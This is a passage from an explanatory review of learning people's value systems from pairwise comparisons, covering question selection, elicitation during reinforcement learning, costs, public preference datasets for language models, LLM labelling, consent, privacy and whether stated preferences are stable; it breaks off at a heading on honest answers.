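If every nurse makes alignment comparisons, coherence can reveal such cases, but a high average may hide them. Suppose the nurses compare ten pairs of rotas for fairness, all agree on nine, and split 60 to 40 on the tenth. A grounding that follows the majority has a coherence of 0.96, which looks like near-consensus, yet the tenth pair may be the one the ward is arguing about. Reporting agreement for each pair would be more informative.

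*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption altogether and gives each person their own scores for the options as well as their own weights. In its example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing, scoring both options from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. In the table, the private car's score comes first in each pair, and the weighted totals are calculated from the published scores.

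| Friend | Power | Tradition | Safety | Weights | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 1 | 7, 1 | 7, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7.0, 1.0 |
| 2 | 6, 2 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 3.6, 4.4 |
| 3 | 2, 6 | 1, 7 | 3, 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2.1, 5.3 |
| 4 | 1, 7 | 1, 7 | 1, 7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0, 7.0 |
| Average scores | 4, 4 | 3, 5 | 3.5, 4 | | |

If the friends adopted the average scores as their shared grounding, car sharing would score at least as well as the private car on every value and better on two. No positive weights could then put the private car first, so the program could not represent friend 1, who strongly prefers it. A grounding chosen for the highest coherence would do little better, since it could reproduce only seven of the friends' twelve alignment comparisons.

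Some of this disagreement, though, comes from people's circumstances rather than from what they mean by a value. Friend 2 gives the private car a low score for safety because he is a bad driver. The others might well agree that a car is unsafe when he is driving. If the description of each option included who was driving, one definition of safety could fit several of the friends. Before concluding that people mean different things by a value, researchers should check whether those people were thinking of different circumstances.

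Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also applied their method to 876 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân survey. Each participant has a 30-entry grid showing which of the five values are relevant to each of the six policies. Two participants differ on at least six entries on average, or a fifth of the grid, as calculated from the published average distance between grids. This suggests that people connect the same values to different policies. But the entries come from the reasons participants gave, and someone who doesn't mention cost may still think it matters, so some of the differences may reflect only how much people said.

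Their second dataset is further removed from the question. Using the European Values Study, they describe 36 countries by the share of respondents who call religion important and by how religious and non-religious respondents feel about divorce and same-sex parents. They treat these attitudes as interpretations of religiosity and permissiveness. But for religious Italians, an alignment judgement would be about whether divorce serves religiosity, which is a different question from whether they accept divorce.

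The method forms groups whose members can accept common scores and common weights, rather than seeking a single consensus. In principle, each person sets a limit on how far the group's value system may depart from their own, but in the experiments the researchers set the same limits for everyone. The strictest limits split the 876 participants into 45 groups, many with a single member, and looser limits produced eight, three or one. With eight groups, turning the region into the country's supplier of sustainable energy came first in one group and last in another. Weights have a common meaning only within a group, where they refer to the same set of scores. A municipality therefore could not compare two groups' weights to learn which group cared more about cost-effectiveness.

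## Choosing which pairs to ask about, and how many

Twenty trips make 190 pairs. If a passenger is willing to judge only nine of them, those nine should be pairs for which the passenger's answer isn't already predictable.

### What an answer reveals about the weights

Suppose one trip leads by a on speed and the other leads by b on cheapness. A passenger with weight w on speed prefers the faster trip if wa > (1 − w)b, that is, if

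w > b/(a + b).

Each overall comparison therefore tests whether the weight is above or below a threshold, which is set by the choice of pair. If the leads are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the fast trip leads by 1 and the cheap trip by 3, the threshold is 0.75. In that case, a passenger's choice of the fast trip rules out three quarters of the possible weights, while a choice of the cheap trip rules out only a quarter.

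A passenger's choice between two trips gives no information about the weights if one trip is better on both values, as in the pairs that the Swiss researchers removed from their survey. The fitting procedure still adjusts the weights in response to such choices. Suppose the better trip leads by 2 on speed and by 1 on cheapness. If w is the weight on speed, the gap between the totals is 2w + (1 − w), or 1 + w. The Bradley–Terry loss falls as this gap widens, so every passenger who picks the better trip pushes the fitted weight towards speed.

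Such pairs are still useful for checking attention if the program leaves them out when it fits the weights. Someone who ticks boxes at random passes one check half the time, but four in a row only one time in sixteen. A failed check doesn't prove carelessness, though. The driver who is afraid of city traffic may reject a route that wins on both efficiency and sustainability because it seems unsafe, and safety isn't on the list of values.

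### Pairs for the grounding

Alignment comparisons call for different pairs. There is no need to ask passengers which of two fares is lower. Asking which trip is more comfortable also yields almost no information if one trip has both fewer changes and a shorter headway. Comfort questions are useful mainly when one trip has fewer changes and the other has a shorter headway, as in the 28 per cent of rail pairs that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues left to their network.

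A pair can be informative for one question and uninformative for another. If a direct train is faster and cheaper than a frequent service with one change, asking a passenger which is more comfortable may help to define comfort, but the passenger's overall choice will probably reveal little about the weights. This is a reason to keep separate lists of pairs for each value and for the overall preference, as the 2025 paper does. In the 2026 paper on societies, an agent who sees a pair answers every question about it, so some uninformative questions are unavoidable.

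The pairs also have to connect every two options through a chain of comparisons. Nineteen pairs are enough to connect 20 trips, but qualitative answers about those pairs usually leave much of the order undetermined.

A complete ranking takes more questions, but far fewer than 190 if each question depends on the earlier answers. The program can insert the trips into a list one at a time, comparing each new trip with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, until it finds the trip's place. For 20 trips this takes at most 69 answers. No method can guarantee a full ranking with fewer than 62, because 20 trips have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders and, in the worst case, each answer rules out no more than half of those that remain. Ranking the trips four times, once for each of three values and once overall, would take at most 276 answers instead of 760. These counts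 assume that the passenger has no ties and makes no mistakes. A single mistake can put a trip in the wrong half of the list.

A network that scores trips from their features links the scores of trips that passengers never compared, because what it learns about changing trains on one trip applies to others. But if passengers compare short trips only with short ones and long trips only with long ones, their answers don't test how the network ranks a short trip against a long one.

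### Random, fixed and adaptive questions

A survey can draw its pairs at random, use a fixed set that somebody designed in advance, as the Swiss rail survey did, or choose each pair in light of the answers so far. The last of these is adaptive questioning, which machine learning researchers call active learning. In the example with two values, and with known scores, the three approaches differ enormously:

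| How the thresholds are chosen | Average range left for the weight after 7 answers | Answers needed to narrow the range to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.22 | 198 |
| Evenly spaced in advance | 0.125 | 99 |
| Always in the middle of the remaining range | 0.008 | 7 |

(The figures for random thresholds are averages that treat all weights and thresholds as equally likely.)

The adaptive method is also the most vulnerable to wrong answers. Suppose a passenger with a weight of 0.9 on speed misreads the first question, at a threshold of 0.5, and picks the cheap trip. The program then searches only below 0.5. Even if she answers the other six questions correctly, it places her weight between 0.492 and 0.5, a narrow range far from the true value. If she makes the same mistake on the evenly spaced questions, her answers at 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875 contradict it, and a weight above 0.875 still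 fits her answers best.

Practical adaptive methods allow for some error, but they still use early answers to choose later questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) used simulations to study when this causes problems in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They focused on moral judgements, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, where people may still be forming their preferences as they answer.

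Most of their simulated agents scored each option by a weighted sum of its 3 to 15 features. Each agent answered 5 to 50 questions, and the researchers checked how many of 1,000 other comparisons the fitted model predicted correctly. They compared choosing pairs at random with two adaptive methods. One picks the pair for which the current model's prediction is least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, takes many models that could explain the answers so far and picks the pair whose answer should best distinguish between them.

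Both adaptive methods beat random pairs while the agents' preferences stayed the same. Keswani and colleagues then changed those preferences partway through. Some agents' preferences were reduced to a single feature, others began to consider more features, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well. When agents kept only their most important feature after 10 questions, the Bayesian method overtook random pairs again within about 10 more. With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods did no better than random pairs for the rest of the 50 questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit preferences that the agents no longer had.

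Adaptive questioning also lost much of its advantage when agents didn't judge by a weighted sum of features, as the program assumed. The further they departed from this model, the smaller the advantage. Some agents followed if-then rules, for example favouring patients over 50 without caring about their exact age. Others gave one feature more weight depending on another, or used information that the program didn't have.

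The effect of inconsistent answers depended on their cause. When agents had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes on options that were close, the Bayesian method still outperformed random pairs, even with a lot of noise. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, neither adaptive method had much advantage unless the variation was small.

All the agents were simulated, so these results show what would happen if people behaved in these ways, but not how often they do. The simulated task was also easier than value system learning in one respect, because the program only had to learn how much each feature counted, not how to score the features. A planner that is still learning to score comfort would calculate its thresholds from scores that may be wrong. It seems safer to start with a fixed set of varied pairs and adapt the questions only once the scores have settled.

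A fixed set also keeps the data useful for other purposes. Keswani and colleagues note that data from adaptive questioning are tied to the model that chose the questions, and other models may not learn well from them. The independently varied questions in the Swiss survey are one reason others could later use the answers to learn value systems.

### Questions during training

A route planner ranks trips that already exist, but a program that learns how to act produces new options as it trains, and some may be unlike anything in the original comparisons. The network will still score them, and if it scores one too high, the program will learn to favour that behaviour.

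In the 2026 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues respond to this problem by asking agents further questions during training. They tried it on two simulated populations. One had 15 firefighters, three for each of five sets of weights on professionalism and proximity. The other had 28 drivers, two for each of 14 sets of weights on reaching their destination, pedestrian safety and a comfortable ride. Every agent started with 200 comparisons for each value and 200 overall, and the researchers held back half of these comparisons for testing.

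The procedure trains policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation:

1. Fit the scores, weights and groups to the initial comparisons until representativeness and the coherence of every value reach 0.85.
2. Let the current policies act for 500 steps in the firefighter task, or 800 in the driving task, while reinforcement learning continues to adjust them.
3. Pick 11 of the 15 firefighters, or 15 of the 28 drivers, at random. Ask each of them to judge 300 pairs (200 for the drivers) of behaviours that the policies have produced, both overall and for each value.
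4. Update the scores, weights and groups, and return to step 2.

The paper compares this with fitting only the initial comparisons, and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm that also collects preferences during training but doesn't form groups. PbMORL can request preferences under any set of weights, including weights that no agent has. Under the new procedure, agents report only their own preferences, which is a clear improvement because a real firefighter would struggle to say which rescue she would prefer if she cared 30 per cent about professionalism.

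These are the average results over ten runs on the held-out comparisons:

| | Initial comparisons only | PbMORL | Further questions during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firefighters** | | | |
| Representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Coherence: professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Coherence: proximity | 0.858 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| **Drivers** | | | |
| Representativeness | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
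| Coherence: achievement | 0.775 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
| Coherence: safety | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| Coherence: comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 |

With the further questions, the model's error rate on overall comparisons fell from 8.5 to 3.2 per cent for the firefighters and from 22.9 to 9.2 per cent for the drivers. The drivers' comfort scores remained poor, even though a perfect score was possible because all the simulated agents shared one definition of comfort.

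The effect on behaviour was much larger. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured how far the best learned policy fell short of the best possible one under the true rewards, using the weights for which the shortfall was greatest. The firefighters' shortfall was about 45 points without further questions and about 0.1 with them. A shortfall of 45 is close to the worst possible, since a step can't score below −1 and a run lasts at most 50 steps, yet the model that produced it got more than 90 per cent of the held-out comparisons right.

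High accuracy on held-out comparisons did not prevent the first method's policies from falling short, because those comparisons involved the same recorded behaviours as the ones used for fitting. PbMORL's results fit this explanation. It was hardly more accurate than the first method on the firefighters' held-out comparisons, but its policies fell short by only about 0.7 points, presumably because it had asked about behaviours that came up in training.

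The reason the held-out scores improved is less clear. The agents who answered further questions supplied far more data, and the paper includes no comparison in which they judged the same number of extra pairs from the original recordings. The initial pairs may also have been poor. Four fifths of the recorded behaviours came from near-optimal policies and the rest from random actions, so about a third of randomly drawn pairs contained one of each. In many of these, the near-optimal run probably wins on both values, which makes those pairs useless for finding the weights. From the initial comparisons alone, the program always found two groups of firefighters, although there were five sets of weights. With further questions, it found four or five.

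### The cost in questions and time

A firefighter answers 200 questions about each of two values and 200 about overall preference, for a total of 600 before any further questions. A driver has three values and so answers 800. Each rail traveller answered nine. At half a minute per answer, that takes a firefighter five hours, a driver six hours and 40 minutes, and a rail traveller less than five minutes. Comparing two courses of action that may each run to dozens of steps probably takes longer than half a minute.

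Half of these answers are used for fitting, so a survey without a test would need only 300 or 400 per person. But without the test, researchers couldn't tell whether the model had learned or memorised, as with the rail data.

Answering the questions during training takes far more time. According to the settings in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' supplement, the firefighter task has 200,000 steps and therefore 400 rounds of questions. With 11 agents judging 300 pairs in each round, every firefighter judges about 88,000 pairs on average. Each pair requires three answers, so a firefighter gives 264,000 answers, which at half a minute each would take 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A driver judges about 27,000 pairs and gives about 107,000 answers. Simulated agents take up no human time, so the researchers had little reason to limit the number of questions, and they say that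 real applications will need fewer during training.

Studies with human participants have generally asked for far fewer answers. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) recruited ten people to judge videos of a simulated robot pressing a button and opening a door. Each person compared 50 pairs of clips per task and had to pick one from each pair. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of negotiations between language models, with 20 comparisons per product. The closest human counterpart to the firefighters' 600 answers is the kidney study that Keswani and colleagues describe, in which Boestler and co-authors asked participants for 60 comparisons in each of ten daily sessions.

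| Study | Answers requested from each person | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss rail survey | 9 | Overall |
| Oh and colleagues | 20 per product | Overall |
| Taranovic and colleagues | 100 (50 for each of two tasks) | Overall |
| Kidney study | 600 over ten days | Overall |
| Simulated firefighters | 600, then about 264,000 in training | Overall and for two values |
| Simulated drivers | 800, then about 107,000 in training | Overall and for three values |

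A robot can learn something from 50 comparisons. When Taranovic and colleagues trained one on 50 answers from one person at a time, the better version of their method succeeded about 12 percentage points more often on each task than a robot that imitated all the recorded behaviour without using the answers. In tests on ten tasks with computer-generated answers, increasing the number of comparisons from 50 to 500 raised average success from 51 to 78 per cent. Part of this gain came from having more recordings to learn from, since plain imitation also improved, from 46 to 57 per cent.

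These labellers judged how well a robot did a job that someone had described to them. Their answers only had to support one score, whereas a value system needs a separate score for each value and a set of personal weights. Fifty comparisons per person would therefore be a low estimate of the number needed to learn a value system from one person's answers alone.

Taranovic and colleagues cut the recordings into short segments because people find long behaviours hard to compare reliably, but very short segments give too little context to judge. When the comparison is about values, a segment may also leave out the behaviour that matters. For example, a firefighter who spends the first minutes preparing equipment looks slow to save lives unless the clip also shows the rescue.

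### Getting by with fewer answers

The easiest way to ask fewer questions is to skip those whose answers can be calculated. Oh and colleagues used formulas to score how much money a buyer saved, how far the buyer brought down the asking price and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. That left only three weights to learn, which they fitted to the pooled answers of 180 people. A rail planner can likewise calculate cost and travel time and ask alignment questions only about comfort. Pooling the overall comparisons, however, gives everybody the same weights, so it cannot be used to learn each agent's own value system.

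If a grounding is shared, people can also divide the alignment questions. The 15 firefighters supplied 1,500 comparisons per value for fitting, and 150 people could supply as many by each answering ten per value. Everyone would still need to judge a few of the same pairs so that researchers could check whether people agree on what the value means.

Grouping does the same for the weights. The 88 rail passengers in the time group made nine choices each, which is too few to estimate each person's weights reliably, but their 792 choices together are enough to estimate a common set. Once the groups exist, we only need a new passenger's answers to identify the best-fitting group, so the only useful pairs are those that the groups' value systems order differently.

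The two most similar rail groups disagree on about 43 per cent of pairs, so nine random pairs include about four that are useful for telling them apart. If a new passenger belongs to one of these groups and answers one question in five wrongly, four useful answers identify the right group about 90 per cent of the time. Nine useful answers raise this to 98 per cent. Choosing the pairs matters even more when groups are more similar. The closest firefighter groups disagreed on only about 5 per cent of pairs, so most sets of nine random pairs would include no useful ones.

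A program can also use answers from similar people without sorting them into groups. Some systems for personalising language models learn a user embedding, a short list of numbers that describes each user's tastes. A new user's first few answers place them roughly among earlier users, and the model estimates the rest of their tastes from the users nearby. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid embeddings, and acknowledge that their method therefore needs more data for new agents. With embeddings, someone with unusual priorities may look typical until they have answered enough questions to show otherwise. If the program also selects questions on the assumption that they are typical, it may take a long time to ask one that would reveal the difference.

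## Large datasets that record who answered

A program can place a new user among earlier ones only if it has many earlier users' answers and a record of which answers came from the same person. The largest public collections of comparisons come from research on language models, where people judge a chatbot's responses to a message, called the prompt. Some of these collections don't show who gave each answer, including an early one from the AI developer Anthropic with 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

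Three other collections keep each person's answers together. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links conversations with language models to a survey of the people who had them. Community Alignment, released by Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, has over three times as many answers per person as PRISM. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had people rank responses to contested prompts and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI released these data, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) added a version built around participants' criteria for a good response.

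Two datasets make useful contrasts. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) released votes from Arena, a service whose users compare the work of two unnamed models. In this dataset, the work was websites. *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) collected rankings from identified participants, but asked them about facts.

| Dataset | People | Answers per person | Form of answer | Ties |
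|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 (median) | Ratings of up to four responses | Kept, as equal ratings |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 (median) | Choice of one response from four | None |
| OpenAI's public-input data | 1,012 | 18 (mean) | Ranking of four responses | Kept |
| Arena web development | Not stated | Not stated | Choice between two websites | Removed |
| SP-Rank | 1,152 | 10 or 12 | Ranking of, or selection from, four or five items | None in full rankings |

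### What one answer contains

In most of these datasets, one answer covers several pairs. PRISM participants opened each conversation with a message, and up to four of 21 language models replied. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The program stored the rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Rating four replies orders six pairs. In each later turn, the top-rated model gave two replies, which made one pair. The median number of conversations per participant was six, and the median number of answers was 19. A participant with those totals gave six opening answers and 13 later ones, which supplied up to 6 × 6 + 13 = 49 pairs.

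A ranking of four responses orders six pairs, so OpenAI's participants supplied about 109 pairs each on average. Choosing one response from four orders only three pairs, because the choice doesn't show how the rejected responses compare with each other. A typical Community Alignment annotator made 67 such choices, which still supplied about 200 pairs.

These numbers are large compared with the nine choices each rail passenger made, but six pairs from one ranking give less information than answers to six separate questions, because some of the pairs follow from the others. A ranking also hides any cyclic preferences that separate questions might have revealed.

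People compare a response only with other responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons connects an answer about eating beef with an answer about a job interview. This breaks one of the conditions under which graded comparisons determine the scores for a value. The break is harmless if the software only ranks responses to the same prompt, because that ranking depends only on the gaps between their scores.

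PRISM's ratings also show how strong each preference is, although Kirk and colleagues warn that such ratings are noisier than rankings and harder to compare between people. They used a tie threshold of 5 points when they ranked the models, but the published definition of discordance has no such tolerance. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised models, reused the dataset because few others have the features that such work needs.

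Each person in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so, as in the Swiss survey, no two people judged the same options. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people answered, so researchers can compare annotators directly on those prompts.

### Two contrasts

The Arena set contains 6,858 votes from July 2026, of which 6,390 are public. Chi and colleagues say each entry contains the user's request, the two websites, a log of how the models built them, and the vote. They list no voter identifier, so from this description nobody can tell which votes came from the same person. A few hundred people may have cast most of them, or nearly every vote may have come from a different person.

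In the main experiments, the best automated judge, a Bradley–Terry model trained on earlier votes, predicted 70.2 per cent of the votes. As with the pooled answers of Thurstone's students, the votes aren't linked to the people who cast them, so nobody can tell whether the other 30 per cent are mistakes or come from people who consistently want something else from a website, such as speed instead of looks.

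Chi and colleagues also removed ties and kept only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. The one-minute minimum excludes careless votes, but probably also some quick votes on pairs where one website was obviously better.

SP-Rank includes participant identifiers, which Arena's set lacks. Its participants ordered countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price. These tasks have the form of alignment comparisons, because people order the options by one named quality, but the dataset has no overall comparisons and each question has a correct answer.

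In most of the question formats, participants also predicted how other people would answer. Hosseini and colleagues use these predictions to find answers that are more common than people expected, which can identify the correct answer when only a minority knows it. In one format, people picked three items out of five and predicted how others would rank all five. Under one voting rule, using the predictions raised agreement with the true order from 0.41 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

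Questions about fairness have no answer key, so the same calculation couldn't show whether Anna or Ben is right about the hospital rota. Predictions of how colleagues will answer could still help researchers interpret Anna's and Ben's answers. If Ben expects most of his colleagues to call the equal rota fairer, but calls the repayment rota fairer himself, he probably hasn't misread the question.

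### Responses that hardly differ

Even when a dataset records who answered, it can't show how much someone cares about a value if all the options serve that value equally well. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot replying to a person in mourning. Some users would like a reply that refers to their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, all four score about the same for religious tradition, so the weight a user gives that value has almost no effect on which reply they choose.

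To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues used 60 everyday prompts and two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study: traditional versus secular values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. When models wrote four responses independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional response and 30 per cent contained one that favoured survival. When the researchers asked each model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

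They used this technique for three of the four responses at the start of each Community Alignment conversation, and the fourth was an ordinary response. OpenAI's researchers similarly had a model list different points of view on a prompt and write responses to match them.

The drawback is that a response written to represent a viewpoint may also be preachier than an ordinary one. Someone who shares the viewpoint may reject the response because of its tone, and if tone isn't on the list of values, the program will attribute the rejection to the viewpoint.

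### Adding the values afterwards

In the three chatbot collections, people mainly said which response they liked better overall, rather than which was more honest or more respectful of tradition.

PRISM comes close to asking this. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite opening response did on qualities such as factuality, fluency and safety, and how much each quality had mattered for their choice. They didn't rate the rejected responses on these qualities, so a factuality score of 85 doesn't show whether the favourite was more factual than the others.

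The survey before the conversations had asked how important the same qualities were in general, and those answers correlated only weakly with the later ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may be responsible, but the weak correlation is a reason not to treat the survey answers as value weights.

OpenAI's participants ranked each set of responses twice, once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world. The second ranking could serve as alignment comparisons for one very broad value, benefit to the world. Researchers have to add any narrower values after collection.

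**Written reasons.** Annotators explained 44 per cent of their choices in Community Alignment, and a program could look for values in these explanations, as others did with the Dutch energy survey. But people usually justify a choice by naming what the chosen response did well. An annotator who picks a blunt response over a gentle one might write only that it was honest. A program could then record that the chosen response was more honest, but not that the rejected one was kinder. If every recorded value favours the chosen response, the pair can't help to estimate how much weight the annotator gives each value.

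**Labels from a language model.** A language model can label every pair for every value, including values on which the chosen response was worse. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this and tested it on 120 hand-labelled comparisons from PRISM. It agreed with the hand labels on 85.8 per cent of pairs for secular versus traditional values, and on 78.3 per cent for self-expression versus survival. With so few pairs, the second figure could plausibly be between 71 and 86 per cent. On responses the team had prepared for a separate survey, accuracy ranged from 80 to 91 per cent across five languages.

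Unequal label accuracy can distort the weights. If the errors fall at random on otherwise clear pairs, the Bradley–Terry model fits a typical score gap of ln(0.858/0.142), or 1.80, to the first set of labels, but only ln(0.783/0.217), or 1.28, to the second. A person who cares equally about both contrasts would then get weights of about 0.42 and 0.58, with the larger weight on the value that the judge labels less reliably, because its scores lie closer together.

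Using the labels also assumes that everyone shares the labeller's idea of the value. The judge's agreement with hand labels shows that it can apply the hand labellers' idea of a traditional response, but an annotator in India or Brazil may have a different one. As with the rail data, coherence can't reveal the difference if everybody's alignment comparisons come from one source. Researchers could check by asking several annotators which of two responses is more traditional, ideally starting with the prompts that at least ten people answered.

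A judge may also mistake a better response for one that better serves a particular value. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. But the model had already been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Similarly, if a judge tends to call the more likeable response "more honest", honesty will appear to explain people's choices even when it played no part in them.

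Preference labels sometimes reveal little because the options are too similar. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) grades the agreeability of responses in Community Alignment. Across 3,144 English-language choices, or 9,432 pairs, the chosen response was as agreeable as the rejected one in 67.8 per cent of pairs, more agreeable in 16.5 per cent and less agreeable in 15.7 per cent. Only about a third of the pairs can help to measure how much people want a chatbot to agree with them. The nearly even split among those pairs suggests that agreeability matters little on average, but it could also arise if some annotators like it and others dislike it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations if the dataset records which annotator made each choice.

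**Rubrics.** A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response. OpenAI's participants saw six criteria for each prompt, rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion was to cite evidence from real trials. Hitzig and colleagues score a response by adding up a contribution from every criterion it meets:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

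They then divide the total by the highest possible score. A criterion with an average rating of 6 from 16 people contributes 12, while one that a single participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10.

In a follow-up study, 982 people, 297 of them new, ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts. Two of the three were rewrites of an earlier favourite, one guided by the rubric and the other only by general helpfulness and clarity. Participants preferred the response with the higher rubric score in a little over 60 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores matched the order of the crowd's average ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. A short version of the rubric, with at most four criteria per prompt, did about as well on both tests.

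Scores built from average ratings predict the average ranking better than they predict individual choices, which isn't surprising. For value system learning, a more useful test would be whether each person's ratings of the criteria predict that person's rankings. The released data appear to allow this test, since they record who gave each rating and ranking.

Somebody would still have to label which criteria belong to the same value. "Cite evidence" applies to one prompt and "express unconditional love" to another, so without those labels a program can't estimate one weight for each value across prompts.

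### Pay and consent

Pay varied widely. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, and Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on the annotator's country and education. OpenAI paid $60 for a survey and five prompts, then $30 for each further prompt. Hosseini and colleagues recruited SP-Rank's participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them 50 cents for finishing, plus another 50 cents if they could recall one of their earlier answers.

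Pay affects the data as well as fairness to the participants. A small fixed fee rewards people for finishing quickly, which can lead to careless answers that distort the learned weights. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but doesn't guarantee attention, so Zhang and colleagues also used a training phase, attention tests and human checks of the written explanations.

Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent and the approval of an ethics board. Inferring people's values from their answers afterwards makes consent harder, because they may not know what a program will infer about them. The Swiss rail passengers, for example, had agreed to a survey about travel. Someone who agrees to compare chatbot responses hasn't obviously agreed to let a program estimate how much they care about tradition. Researchers who plan such an inference should describe it in the consent form and explain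 who will be able to use the results.

### The privacy of a value profile

PRISM records each participant's age, ethnicity, religion and country of birth, unless they declined to say. It also includes a description of their values in their own words and their conversations about subjects such as abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with pseudonymous identifiers, checked the text for personal details and prohibited users of the data from identifying anyone, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain.

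Linking each person's answers makes the data useful for learning value systems, but it also means that one recognisable remark can expose everything else the person said. A value profile adds to the risk because it can reveal something that no single answer did. A participant who never mentions religion might still get a high weight on tradition, and an employer or a political campaign could misuse that.

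Publishing only the value systems of groups and keeping individual records private would not protect a person who is the only member of a group, because the group's weights are that person's profile. Many groups in Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' strictest grouping had only one member.

### People missing from the sample

PRISM includes people born in 75 countries, but all of them speak English, and the sample skews white, Western and educated. OpenAI's participants had to read English and lived in 19 countries, with about a third of the participants in the United States. Community Alignment collected answers in Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi as well as English, but from only five countries. A subset of 2,215 of its annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or region. Arena's set excludes votes from the European Union, the United Kingdom and several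 neighbouring countries. SP-Rank's participants came from the eastern United States.

More answers from the same participants can't make up for these gaps. A group missing from the data can't get its own value system, and its members have no influence on the shared meaning of the values.

Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of participants matters by having random samples of 100 Americans from PRISM choose one language model for everybody. Compared with the models chosen by representative samples, those chosen by all-white samples tended to suit the whole US sample slightly better but non-white participants worse. In value system learning, representativeness measures fit only for the agents in the dataset, so it can be high even when the learned value systems are a poor fit for everyone the survey didn't reach.

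## Whether stated preferences reflect stable underlying ones

Even for the people who did take part in a survey, high representativeness shows only that the value systems fit their answers. It doesn't show that the answers describe their values. Suppose a passenger ticks the direct train rather than a cheaper one with a change. To treat that tick as evidence of her value weights, we have to assume four things:

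1. She ranked the two trips before anyone asked her.
2. She ticked the trip that she ranks higher.
3. She would tick the same trip next week.
4. Her ranking comes from scoring each trip on each value and adding up the weighted scores.

In the 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues state a version of the first assumption when they claim that people have "some inherent value alignment function" for each value, which is "difficult to elicit or unknown". On this view, the passenger already has a comfort score for every train, and the survey only has to measure it. The claim follows earlier work on values, and the paper does not test it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues are more cautious in the 2026 paper on agents. They cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that fast intuitions drive most moral judgements, and they accept that any computable model of values simplifies.

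### Preferences made up on the spot

The best-known evidence against ready-made rankings is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. In a typical experiment, people choose between two bets, one with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a large prize, and separately name a price for each. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone who based both answers on a single ranking, without error, would favor the same bet both times.

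According to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026), psychologists have usually taken this result to mean that people have no stable preference for the question to uncover, but construct one while answering, and that the form of the question affects what they construct. Slovic's article *The construction of preference* (1995) is part of this line of work.

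If that is right, how a survey collects the grounding matters. The 2026 paper on agents suggests converting ratings into graded answers. Ratings resemble the prices in the betting experiments, and comparisons resemble the choices. A passenger's ratings could therefore give one comfort ranking and her comparisons another, with nothing to show which is the real one.

The usual reply is that people have well-formed preferences about familiar choices. A commuter who picks between the same two connections every morning has had time to settle on one, whereas most people have never had to decide who should get a kidney. Practice may help even with unfamiliar choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge kidney patients in several sessions, and many participants relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. The researchers suggest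 that these participants may have been working out what they thought, but add that tired people might simplify in the same way.

A preference can be stable even if it is constructed on the spot. If the passenger works out her answer afresh each time but always from the same concerns, she will keep choosing the same trip. That consistency is enough for a route planner, whose alignment function would then summarise how she judges trips when asked, whether or not she had a score in mind beforehand. Constructed preferences are a problem when they depend on the layout of the form or the day of the week, which researchers can test by asking again with a different layout or on another day.

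### Honest answers

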